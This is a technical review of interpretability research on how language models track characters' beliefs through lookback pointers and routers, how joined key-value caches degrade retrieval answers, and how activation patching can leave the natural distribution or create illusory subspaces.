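For *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote CausalToM, a set of very simple stories. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think.) In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant, where Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. In the basic version, neither sees what the other does, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" about a container that the character did not fill. In the other version, extra sentences state who can observe whom. The researchers needed new stories because their exchanges require pairs of stories that differ in one detail, and changing one detail in existing tests can make the rest of the story incoherent.

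The question comes after the story, so the model can't work out the answer in advance. It can only store the facts in a form that a later question can find. Prakash and colleagues describe the retrieval as a *lookback*, which has three parts:

- The *payload* is the information that the model will need.
- The *address* sits next to the payload, in the residual stream of the same token.
- The *pointer* sits at a later token and derives from the same source as the address.

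The pointer produces attention's query and the address produces the key, so a match between them brings the payload forward to the later token.

To answer a question about Bob's bottle, Llama-3-70B-Instruct seems to use two lookbacks in a row. Both rely on ordering IDs, codes that mark whether something came first or second.

1. In the *binding lookback*, the activation at "beer" has the address "first character, first container" and the payload "first drink". The question about Bob and the bottle produces a matching pointer at the last token, which retrieves "first drink".
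2. In the *answer lookback*, "first drink" becomes the pointer. It matches an address at "beer", where the payload is the word itself.

If this is right, then in some layers the last token must contain a drink's place in the story but not yet its name.

### The patch that turns coffee into beer

The researchers tested this with pairs such as the following:

- Base story: Bob fills the bottle with beer, then Carla fills the cup with coffee.
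- Source story: Carla fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink.

Both stories end by asking what Carla believes the cup contains. The answers are "coffee" and "tea". The researchers then copied the activation at the last token from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. The outcome depends on what that activation contains:

| Content of the copied activation | Answer in the base run |
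|---|---|
| the word "tea" | tea |
| "what Carla put in the cup" | coffee |
| "the drink that came first" | beer |

The model answered "beer" when the patch was applied anywhere from layer 34 to layer 52, and "tea" in all 80 cases when it was applied after layer 56. So the model apparently replaces the pointer with the word between layers 52 and 56.

The answer "beer" is evidence of the strongest of the three grades, because neither run gives it by itself. It also rules out a pointer made of names, which would have left the answer as "coffee". The researchers got the same results whether they copied the whole activation, which requires no trained map, or only a subspace selected by a trained mask.

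### Replacing "beer" with "beer"

To find the addresses, Prakash and colleagues used a source story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the base run with those at the same words in the source run. Carla's cup contains coffee in both stories, but after the exchange the model answered "beer". The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. The activation at "beer" now had the labels of the second character, container and drink, which are the labels the model looks up when asked about Carla.

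In a related experiment, the result depended on whether the activations at the drinks were frozen. The researchers replaced the activations at the characters and containers with those from a story that introduced the characters and containers in reverse order. With the activations at the drinks frozen, patching in layers 20 to 34 changed the answer to "beer". When the model recomputed the drinks, the answer mostly stayed at "coffee", because the address and the pointer both derive from the patched-in labels and so still matched. An experimenter who had only tried recomputing might have concluded that the activations at the names contain no labels.

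### When Bob can see Carla

If a sentence says that Bob can observe Carla, he should know what is in her cup. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. At the sentence about Bob and Carla, the model creates a code for who sees whom. Later tokens use a copy of the code to retrieve information about the observed character.

They exchanged activations between a story in which the character cannot see the other character and one in which he can, to test whether the answer would change from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching only the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23. Patching only the question and the tokens after it worked from about layer 31 onward. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because changing only the pointer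 or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

The payload of this lookback is probably the ordering ID of the observed character, but the experiments used only two characters, so they can't distinguish this from other possibilities.

### How far the lookbacks extend

All these experiments use only stories about which the model answers correctly. This excludes few stories for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which was right about 95 percent of the time without visibility sentences and 92 percent with them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right only 72 and 31 percent of the time. The lookbacks therefore may not explain what happens in models that fail at the task.

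Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. With three characters, containers and drinks, none of the three models could reliably handle the visibility sentences. Without those sentences, Qwen used the same two lookbacks as before.

Each container in CausalToM has only one content, so a character is either right about it or has no belief about it. The model therefore never has to keep track of two contents for one container, which is the hardest part of false belief. BigToM, an older and more varied set of stories, does include such cases. In one of its stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk while she is busy. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activation from an unrelated story, whose answer was the first of its two possible states, into a run on Noor's story whose answer was "almond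 milk". With patches in layers 33 to 51, the model answered "oat milk", so the pointer from the unrelated story had selected the pitcher's other content.

They call the BigToM results preliminary because they could not run all the experiments on its stories. The subspaces that encode the pointer also differed considerably between BigToM and CausalToM. The model seems to use the same kind of code in both, but along different directions.

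### Two colours for one cup

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, put the conflict into the text itself:

"Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two sentences varied at random, so a model that repeated the last colour would be right only half the time. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, with a few worked examples in the prompt.

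The *value slot* is a subspace at the colour's token that holds a colour but no mark of whether that colour is believed or real. Steele and colleagues, who named it, used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that controls the model's answers about beliefs. They then used the same subspace to change the answers about reality, which should have worked badly if it contained a mark of belief. On a scale where 1 means that the subspace controls both kinds of answer equally well, it scored 0.95 in Qwen, 0.89 in Mistral and 0.87 in OLMo, while a random subspace scored about 0.03.

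The researchers found the separation at the last token of the question. The models usually complete the neutral question "The cup is" with the real colour, red. The researchers copied part of an activation into its last token from a different text, in which somebody has a belief about another object in another colour, such as a green bowl. The answer would become "green" if the copied part carried a colour, or "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, if it carried only the choice between belief and reality. The answer was "blue" every time. A splice in the other direction changed answers from Anna's belief to the real colour just as reliably.

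Steele and colleagues call the part that makes this choice a *router*, and they found separate routers for belief and for reality. When they used one router's directions in place of the other's, the effect was at most 0.16 of the proper router's effect in the three main models, and at most 0.28 in further runs with Qwen. The limit for calling the routers separate was 0.30, which they set before the runs with Mistral and OLMo.

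Because distributed alignment search can find pathways that the model doesn't normally use, the researchers also removed the router's directions from ordinary runs. In OLMo, accuracy fell from 96 to 0 percent on beliefs and from 100 to 2 percent on reality, while removing random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the router's directions without intervention.

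The experiments use only a few sentence patterns and a small set of colours. The smaller Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters, answered both kinds of question well enough on only one of five samples of texts. Inserting the belief router into a Qwen run that was already giving Anna's belief should have changed nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. The researchers think the inserted activations were slightly unusual for the model.

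### Stated and inferred beliefs

A text can also imply a belief without stating it. Suppose Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. The model should infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed whom Carol sees, the answer changed in 99 percent of cases. When the text stated the belief, a sentence about who sees whom left the answer the same in 95 to 100 percent of cases. The model therefore needs an extra step to infer a belief that the text doesn't state.

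The models still represent stated and inferred beliefs in much the same subspace. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind of belief had 0.74 to 0.97 of its usual effect on the other. The transfer was less even in Qwen2.5-7B after instruction training, where the subspace trained on stated beliefs had only 0.47 of its usual effect on inferred ones, while the subspace trained on inferred beliefs had 0.89 of its usual effect on stated ones.

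Steele and colleagues say the extra step is the visibility lookback. That is plausible, but they tested it only by changing the text and have not located it inside the network.

### Fiction, counterfactuals and time

Belief is one of several contexts in which a thing can have a second value. A flower may be red in reality but purple in a portrait, and it may have been white yesterday. Formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, treats these cases separately because they support different inferences. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier argued instead that speakers build all these contexts, which he called mental spaces, with the same operation.

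A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tests which of these a language model resembles. The researchers trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as "If things were different", and applied it unchanged to beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is full control, the average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Subspaces trained on paintings transferred less well.

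This supports a shared mechanism, but less firmly than the results on belief support a separate router. The researchers had set 0.7 as the threshold for a shared mechanism, and some individual runs with Qwen and Falcon fell below it. The three models are also the small ones that could not reliably work out what a character had seen in the tests from the belief paper. The directions might instead transfer between contexts simply because they carry colours. A control with paintings in Qwen counts against this explanation, because the answer changed to the text's own colour rather than the inserted one.

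Some contexts contain others, as in "Alice used to believe the cup was blue". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same value slot for this past belief as for a present one, with a transfer of 0.90, but the routers did not transfer between the two at all. A photograph inside a painting gave the same pattern. Adding a layer of context seems to require a new router but no new kind of storage.

### What rewording and nesting do

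The texts in these experiments are short and uniform. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues varied the wording in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025). They gave 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models BigToM stories, each followed by a statement, for example that the pitcher contains almond milk. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether it was true from the character's point of view.

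Probes for the truth reached 95 percent accuracy even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Probes for the character's view were less accurate, at about 80 percent in Llama-2-13B and 60 percent in Pythia-12B, and much more sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement generally lowered their accuracy, as did adding an irrelevant second statement. Noting that the statement referred to the end of the story also lowered it, although the researchers had expected this to help. Stating the character's initial belief raised it. The probes for the truth stayed at about 95 percent or higher under all these changes.

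This means that a subspace found with one set of sentences can't be assumed to work with another. It doesn't refute the lookbacks or the router, because the models are older and a probe at the last token can fail when the information has moved to other directions, as it seems to do between CausalToM and BigToM. Steele and colleagues tested such transfer only narrowly, by changing the verb rather than the whole story. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

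Bortoletto and colleagues corrected many errors with a steering vector computed from right and wrong answers. Llama-2-13b-chat's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 56 to 94 percent. It answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly for 91 percent of stories, up from 47 percent, so the vector did not merely favour one kind of answer. The model probably already had much of what it needed but had failed to use it.

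Current models still make errors that look like failures of selection. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses stories with questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. Each name added to a question changes which event in the story matters. Without extended reasoning, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5 percent on questions about one character's belief and 20.0 percent on questions that nested four. With reasoning, the average for four levels was 60.5 percent.

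In Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, You and colleagues blocked attention from the question to one paragraph of the story at a time. Many of the models' wrong answers would have been right for a shorter question that left out the last names in the chain. For these errors, the paragraph supporting the shorter question's answer mattered most in 81 percent of cases in Gemma and 90 percent in Qwen. The models had retrieved a real belief from the story, but from the wrong perspective. This fits a faulty pointer or router better than a lost record, although blocking a paragraph can't show whether the model had stored the right belief correctly.

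*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) attributes much of the gap on such tests to difficulty tracking the state of the world, rather than beliefs, because the gap is much smaller when models receive a reliable record of that state.

### Whether the two accounts agree

Steele and colleagues regard the lookback and the router as stages of one mechanism. In both accounts, the value stays at its own token until a question requires it, and the question's last token first contains something that selects a value and later contains the answer.

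They differ on how the model selects it. In CausalToM the pointer consists of ordering IDs, and nothing marks the content as a belief. Order alone can't explain the router, because the belief came first in some of Steele and colleagues' texts and second in others. A pointer to "the first colour" would have led to Anna's belief only about half the time. A choice between belief and reality isn't enough either, because if Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is green, the model must also identify whose belief the question is about.

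The simplest way to combine them is a pointer with components for the character, the object and the choice between belief and fact. The experiments so far are compatible with this but don't establish it. Steele and colleagues changed the residual stream at the question, not the queries that attention computes from it, and they say someone must test the queries before identifying the router with a pointer.

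### Whether an untagged slot stores a belief

The two colours seem to be stored separately. With different routers, the same text yields "blue" or "red", so both must be available at once. The missing tag helps with splicing, because if the slot for "red" contained a mark of reality, an experimenter who moved it into Anna's belief would move the mark too. The transfer scores show that the same directions control both kinds of answer, but they don't complete the test of modularity, because they don't show that changing Anna's colour leaves the real one unchanged.

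The slot alone is also not a belief, because "blue" is Anna's belief only if something outside the slot links it to her. That link may still be at the same token. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour's activation classified with perfect accuracy, at every layer from 1 to 28, whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. In lookback terms, the slot could be the payload, and the information about which sentence the colour came from could be part of the address.

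If so, the result depends on how much of the activation an experimenter copies. Swapping only the slot would change what Anna believes. Copying the whole activation at "red" over the one at "blue" would also copy the mark of reality, and the model might then represent two colours as real and none as a belief.

Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions for calling an internal state a belief. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested whether what models themselves treat as true meets four of these conditions: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they study meet such conditions, but one of their experiments is relevant to use. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a text that stated an object's colour and involved no false belief, along with a rule that blue and green things go to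 Anna and red and brown things to Ben. Directions trained to change the colour the model reported did so every time, but never changed who received the object. Directions trained to change the recipient did so every time, and also changed the reported colour in 32 percent of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B.

After such a splice, a model can call a blue cup red and still give it to Anna, so the model is confused in Feng and Steinhardt's sense.

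## Joining passages that the model read separately

The exchanges so far replaced activations at a few words. Engineers make much larger splices to save computing time. A program that answers questions from a document collection usually puts several retrieved passages in front of each question, and the model must process them all before answering. If engineers run the model on each passage once and store the resulting keys and values, they can join the stored caches whenever a question needs them. Each passage's keys and values then come from a separate source run, and the model only has to process the question.

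### What the joined text would have given

Passages that the model reads separately all start at position zero, so their positions overlap once an engineer joins them. With rotary embeddings, the engineer can correct this exactly by rotating the stored keys, as Feng and Steinhardt did, here by the distance δ that each passage has moved:

R(δ) R(p) = R(p + δ)

where R(p) is the rotation for position p. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, tested this step alone by passing the cache of a single note from one run of Qwen3-8B to another. Without the correction, the second run answered worse than it would have with no note at all. With it, the answers were nearly as good as if the model had processed the note afresh.

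The correction can't restore the missing attention from a passage B to the passage A before it. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, write what B loses as

Δ = KV(B | A) − KV(B | ∅)

The first term is B's keys and values when the model reads B after A, and the second is the same quantities when it reads B alone. Only the first passage in the joined context loses nothing by being read separately, because no passage would have preceded it.

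Transformers give the first token of a text a lot of attention, whatever that token is, an effect known as an *attention sink*. Twenty joined caches contain twenty such tokens instead of the usual one.

If the model's stored passages were perfectly modular, joining them would not hurt its performance. Δ would be zero, or would contain nothing the model needs, and the question's tokens could still attend to every passage and combine the facts.

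Δ is not always empty. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) gave GPT-OSS-120B a sentence stating the user's name, followed by a document, and kept only the cache of the part after the name. When they reused that cache and asked for the name, the model produced it for 35 of 100 names in at least one of three attempts. It never produced the name when the original run had not contained it. They prompted the model to recall the name just after the document, which probably encouraged it to copy the name forward, so the rate may be lower for ordinary documents.

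### How much the join costs

Ikeda and colleagues also compared joined caches with ordinary processing. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | No documents | Ordinary processing | Reused caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| QASPER (one scientific paper) | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| HotpotQA (several articles) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (several articles) | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
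| MuSiQue (several articles) | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

The first row involves no join between passages, because the whole paper was one cache placed after a new system prompt. The other datasets contain *multi-hop* questions, which require facts from more than one article. When the researchers supplied only the relevant articles, the loss shrank, but the score on 2WikiMultihopQA still fell from 0.78 to 0.57.

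Shi and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters and 2,150 questions. They measured how much of the documents' benefit survives:

share recovered = (score with joined caches − score without documents) / (score with ordinary processing − score without documents)

With corrected positions, average recovery was 0.63 for scientific papers, 0.55 for other single documents and 0.21 for multi-hop questions. The single documents had been cut into windows of 512 tokens, so dividing one document also does harm. On multi-hop questions, Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.41 and Qwen3-8B only 0.03, so a result from one model is weak evidence about transformers in general.

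In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model choose among several candidate answers. With reused caches, its final accuracy could look stable even though it often chose different candidates than it did with ordinary processing.

### Whether facts within one passage survive

These results suggest that separate facts survive the join and only inferences across passages suffer. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues defend this view with an exact property of attention. The output of attention over two sets of keys is a weighted average of its outputs over each set:

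o = (1 − μ) o(B) + μ o(A)

where μ is the share of attention that goes to A. A question can therefore read a fact from B even if the model computed B's cache alone. In their test with two-page documents, accuracy on questions that needed one page stayed at 0.57. On questions that needed both pages, it fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in one type of model and from 0.28 to 0.15 in another.

But the formula doesn't guarantee that the model will find the fact, because joining changes the stored keys, which μ depends on. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, joined caches in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without retraining it. Accuracy fell by 19 and 26 points on two multi-hop datasets. It also fell by 9 and 10 points on two datasets whose questions mostly need a single passage.

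Peng, Tang and Jia (2026) studied this second kind of loss in *Where Should a KV-Cache Repair Budget Go?* They kept the passage with the answer in a fixed place and varied the passages around it. They counted only questions that the model failed without the passages and answered correctly with ordinary processing, so the score before joining was 100 percent. Any disturbance could only lower it, and chance may explain some of the smaller losses.

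Across three models and four datasets, joining separately read passages lost 11 to 92 percent of the answers when the surrounding text came from Thoreau's *Walden*, and 19 to 100 percent when it consisted of passages similar to the one that held the answer. On general-knowledge questions, 40 to 63 percent of the answers named something that appeared in one of these similar passages but not in the one that held the answer.

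The model seems to have trouble selecting the right passage. When Peng and colleagues ranked the joined passages by the attention they received from the question, the right one came first in at most 18.8 percent of cases. When ranked by total attention, the passage just before the question usually came first. Order labels may add to the problem, though this is a conjecture. If a model numbers people as they appear, it restarts the count in every passage it reads alone, so several people get the label for "first".

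To find the damage, Peng and colleagues replaced parts of the joined cache with the keys and values from ordinary processing. Replacing all the passages around the one with the answer helped more than replacing that passage itself, and recovered 41 to 73 percent of the loss on three of the datasets. The answer therefore probably survived in its own passage's cache, which this replacement left unchanged. The evidence isn't conclusive, because later passages had attended to the answer in the ordinary run, so their keys and values might contain a copy of it.

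Replacing a single surrounding passage rarely made a difference. The results fit a formula in which every separately read passage j adds a weight w(j) to the odds of failure:

(1 − R) / R = c + Σ w(j)

R is the share of answers that survive, and c is what remains after restoring all the surrounding passages. Small disturbances add up, so a test with two passages can miss a loss that is severe with thirty.

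Peng and colleagues repaired the passage containing the answer either by inserting its keys and values from ordinary processing or by recomputing them on top of the joined caches. Recomputing preserved 13 to 38 percentage points more of the answers in all seven settings they tested, although the recomputed values were still far from the ordinary ones. An activation from an ordinary run can therefore work worse in a spliced state than one computed within that state.

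### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *CacheBlend*, recompute a small share of the tokens. Their example is a question about how many more World Cup goals Messi scored than Ronaldo, with each player's record in a separate passage. With joined caches, the model rambled and did not give the right answer. CacheBlend works as follows:

1. Process the whole joined text in the first layer and compare the results with the stored keys and values.
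2. Select the tokens that differ most, on the assumption that they depend most on other passages.
3. Recompute only those tokens in the next layer, letting them attend to everything before them.
4. Narrow the selection gradually in later layers, so that the average is about 15 percent of the tokens.

In tests with three models and six passages per question, the scores stayed within 0.02 of ordinary processing. Later results are less favourable. *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) reports that recomputing 15 percent of the tokens raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only to the level of the 3-billion-parameter version on two datasets. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues found that the missing information is spread over most tokens, so even an ideal selection would need about half of them. But the information occupies only about 32 directions, and they restore it by adding a small stored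 correction. Computing this correction requires running the model on A and B together once, so the correction supplies the missing interaction and doesn't show that the model can do without it.

*APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) adjusts attention without recomputing anything. It puts the same short prefix before every passage and keeps only one copy in the joined context, which removes the repeated beginnings. It also divides the passages' attention scores by a temperature below 1, which concentrates attention on the best matches, and rescales the total attention to the passages. On prompts made of worked examples, models lost 49 percent of their performance on average with plain joining, but kept 93 percent with these adjustments. The remaining gap was largest on mathematical word problems.

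Yang and colleagues also explain why separately computed caches can be joined. The keys of first tokens from different texts point in almost the same direction, and later keys lie at similar angles to them, which gives all the passages a common frame of reference. When they rotated the first key of each passage around a different random axis, performance with joined caches collapsed once the rotation exceeded 90 degrees, while ordinary processing was unaffected.

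Different versions of a model can share this frame too. When Shi and colleagues joined caches from a sibling model or from the base model before its later training, scores fell by less than 0.01 on average. Scores fell by 0.17 to 0.21 when the caches came from a model with a separate pretraining run.

The same comparison tested the repairs under equal conditions. The numbers are shares recovered, averaged over the five models:

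| Method | Scientific papers | Other single documents | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected positions only | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| CacheBlend | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| First two tokens of each passage recomputed | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| APE | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Block-Attention (retrained model) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

APE removes more than a third of the loss on multi-hop questions without passing any information between passages. At least that part of the loss must therefore come from how the question's tokens distribute their attention, not from inferences the model failed to make while reading. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues reached a different conclusion for their own tasks, because they could reproduce the loss in a single run just by blocking B's attention to A. Both findings may be right, since joining two pages adds only one extra beginning, while Shi and colleagues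 joined up to 43 pieces.

### Training a model to read separate passages

Ma, Wang and Lan trained their Llama model on texts in which no passage could attend to another and only the final block, which contained the question, could attend to all of them. After 500 to 1,000 training steps, average accuracy on the four datasets rose from 49.9 to 70.0 percent. A model trained on the same data with ordinary attention reached 71.3 percent. *KVLink* (2025) partly reconnects the passages by adding a few tokens after each one that can attend to all earlier passages. It trains these tokens together with the model.

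Block-Attention's success shows that separate records can contain enough information to answer multi-hop questions if the question and answer tokens combine it. It doesn't show that ordinary models store text this way, because the training may change both how the model records a passage and how it reads the record. Two of the four datasets also supplied training questions. When Shi and colleagues trained five other models with the published recipe, four scored lower even with ordinary processing. Peng and colleagues found that a released model with this training still lost 60 percent of the answers on one general-knowledge dataset.

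### Trained caches and merged states

Training can also change the cache instead of the model. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu et al., 2025) introduced the *cartridge*, a short key-value cache that stands in for a much longer text. Gradient descent adjusts the cache's keys and values until the model answers questions about the text as it would with the full text in its context, so a cartridge is already a synthesized state before anyone combines it with another.

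Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that a model could answer questions across several cartridges without joint training. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) points out that they demonstrated this only on pairs. Hardalov and colleagues found in *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) that with 20 separately trained cartridges, accuracy on five-option questions fell to 26.0 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 77.8 percent when they trained each cartridge with some of the other sources present.

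*State-space models* such as Mamba offer another way to combine texts. They have no cache that grows with the text, only a state h of fixed size that they update at every token:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the layer's input, and A(t) and B(t) control how much the state keeps and adds. Because the update is linear in h, the state after two passages is the second passage's own state plus a faded copy of the first's. In the lowest layer, adding two separately computed states in this way comes close to reading the passages together. In higher layers it is less accurate, because the inputs there already depend on the earlier text.

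*State Soup* (2024) gave a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters separate sets of 32 examples of a task, then mixed the resulting states. The mixtures improved the model's performance on that task. *Studying the Soupability of Documents in State Space Models* (2025) pooled the states of whole documents. After full fine-tuning, a Mamba2 model could answer multi-hop questions from the pooled state, often as well as a model that had read the documents together. Averaging key-value caches in Llama 3 8B worked poorly by comparison, perhaps because each cache entry belongs to a particular token, so averaging mixes entries from unrelated tokens.

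## When a splice leaves the natural distribution

The *natural distribution* is the range of activations a model has when it runs on ordinary text without intervention. Every cache in a joined context comes from an ordinary run, and so does every activation copied from one story into another, but the model may never have processed those parts together. If the combination falls outside the natural distribution, the later layers get inputs that training did not prepare them for, and the splice can produce the predicted answer by a route the model never uses on ordinary text.

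Almost no splice matches a natural state exactly, so an experimenter needs to know how far a given splice departs from the natural distribution and whether that departure affects the answer.

### How natural parts make an unnatural whole

Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius r around zero. Take two points on its edge:

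source = (r, 0)
base = (0, r)

Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), and its distance from the centre is

√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Both originals are natural, but the result lies well outside the disc. Most exchanges are less extreme, and if the points fill the disc evenly, only about 9 percent of random exchanges produce a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues also prove that every exchange stays inside the natural distribution only if each coordinate can take any of its values whatever the others are. If the distribution's shape is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the axes first, so the box would have to line up with the rotated axes. A model could therefore store two facts in separate coordinates and still fail this condition, if some values of one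 never occur with some values of the other.

They then measured the departure for three common methods. For mean-difference patching, they repeated Feng and Steinhardt's swap of binding labels in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts. For sparse autoencoders, they replaced 2,000 activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. For DAS, they used the experiment in which Alpaca checks a price. In each case they used the *earth mover's distance* to compare the altered activations with the natural ones the intervention was meant to imitate. This distance is roughly how far, on average, the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other.

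With all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between natural activations. Even mean-difference patching, which adds only one fixed vector, left the natural distribution. But the measurement doesn't show that the original conclusions were wrong, because a large departure may have no effect on the answer.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Suppose that the next layer reads an activation h by multiplying it with a matrix W. The *null-space* of W contains every vector v for which Wv = 0, so adding such a vector changes nothing:

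W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

If W just adds two coordinates, (2, 5) and (102, −95) both give 7. The second may be far from any natural activation, but that can't affect anything after W.

The same idea works for the whole remaining network. Let ψ be everything the network computes after the patched layer, and let X be a set of activations. The *behavioural null-space* is

N(ψ, X) = all v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

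Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural distribution *harmless* to many claims if it lies in this space. It need not be small or simple. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 7 with 0.2 changes no output, though it may create a combination that no input produces.

*Pernicious divergence* changes the answer through a mechanism that the model does not naturally use. It typically activates a *hidden pathway*, a route through the network that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct one in a small network that sorts activations into classes A and B. Each class has two natural activations:

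A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The network outputs "A" if any of three units is active. Two of the units are each active for one natural A activation. The third computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and is active only if the result is positive. For the four natural activations the results are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the third unit is never active for any of them.

An experimenter now subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally respond to A stay inactive, but the third unit outputs 0.5, so the network outputs "A". Adding the same vector to the other B activation also produces "A", but through a unit that the network does use for natural A inputs. The experimenter would count both as successes and couldn't tell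 them apart from the network's output.

When Grant and colleagues project the altered activation back onto the range spanned by the A activations, the network no longer outputs "A", and they take this as confirmation that the departure caused the first success. The check is imperfect because the projection gives the average of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which no input produces either, and for which none of the three units is active.

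A patch can also do damage that does not appear in the tested contexts, which Grant and colleagues call a *dormant behavioural change*. In their example, they add a class C and a number representing context to the network. Natural activations never lead to C when this number is below 1, but patched activations lead to C once it exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see a perfect result.

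Whether a departure from the natural distribution does harm depends on the claim. Steering work usually claims only that a vector can make the network answer "A", and a hidden pathway supports that claim as well as any other pathway would. But a hidden pathway defeats the stronger claim that the network recognises A using this direction. A departure in a layer's null-space is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but it can falsify a claim about what one of the layer's connections contributes, since large contributions may cancel.

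### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a way in which a search for the right subspace can itself create a hidden pathway. Their example is a network that copies a number x from its input to its output through three units:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Only h3 carries the input number to the output. Unit h1 is *disconnected*, meaning it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit h2 is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5.

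| What the experimenter exchanges | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (h1 + h2)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last exchange appears to work perfectly, although h3 still holds the old value. It combines two directions, h1 and h2, that have no effect when exchanged alone. The source and base differ along h1, and the exchange spreads this difference across both units, which activates h2. DAS trains only on outputs, so its training objective doesn't favor h3 over this combination.

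To find a real case, Makelov and colleagues used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction carrying the signal, once among that MLP's units and once in the residual stream after the layer. They then measured how much an exchange along each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

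| What they exchanged | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part that can't influence the output by itself, and exchanging the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual stream shows what a sound result looks like, because all three exchanges agree. (Nothing in the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that column they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't read.)

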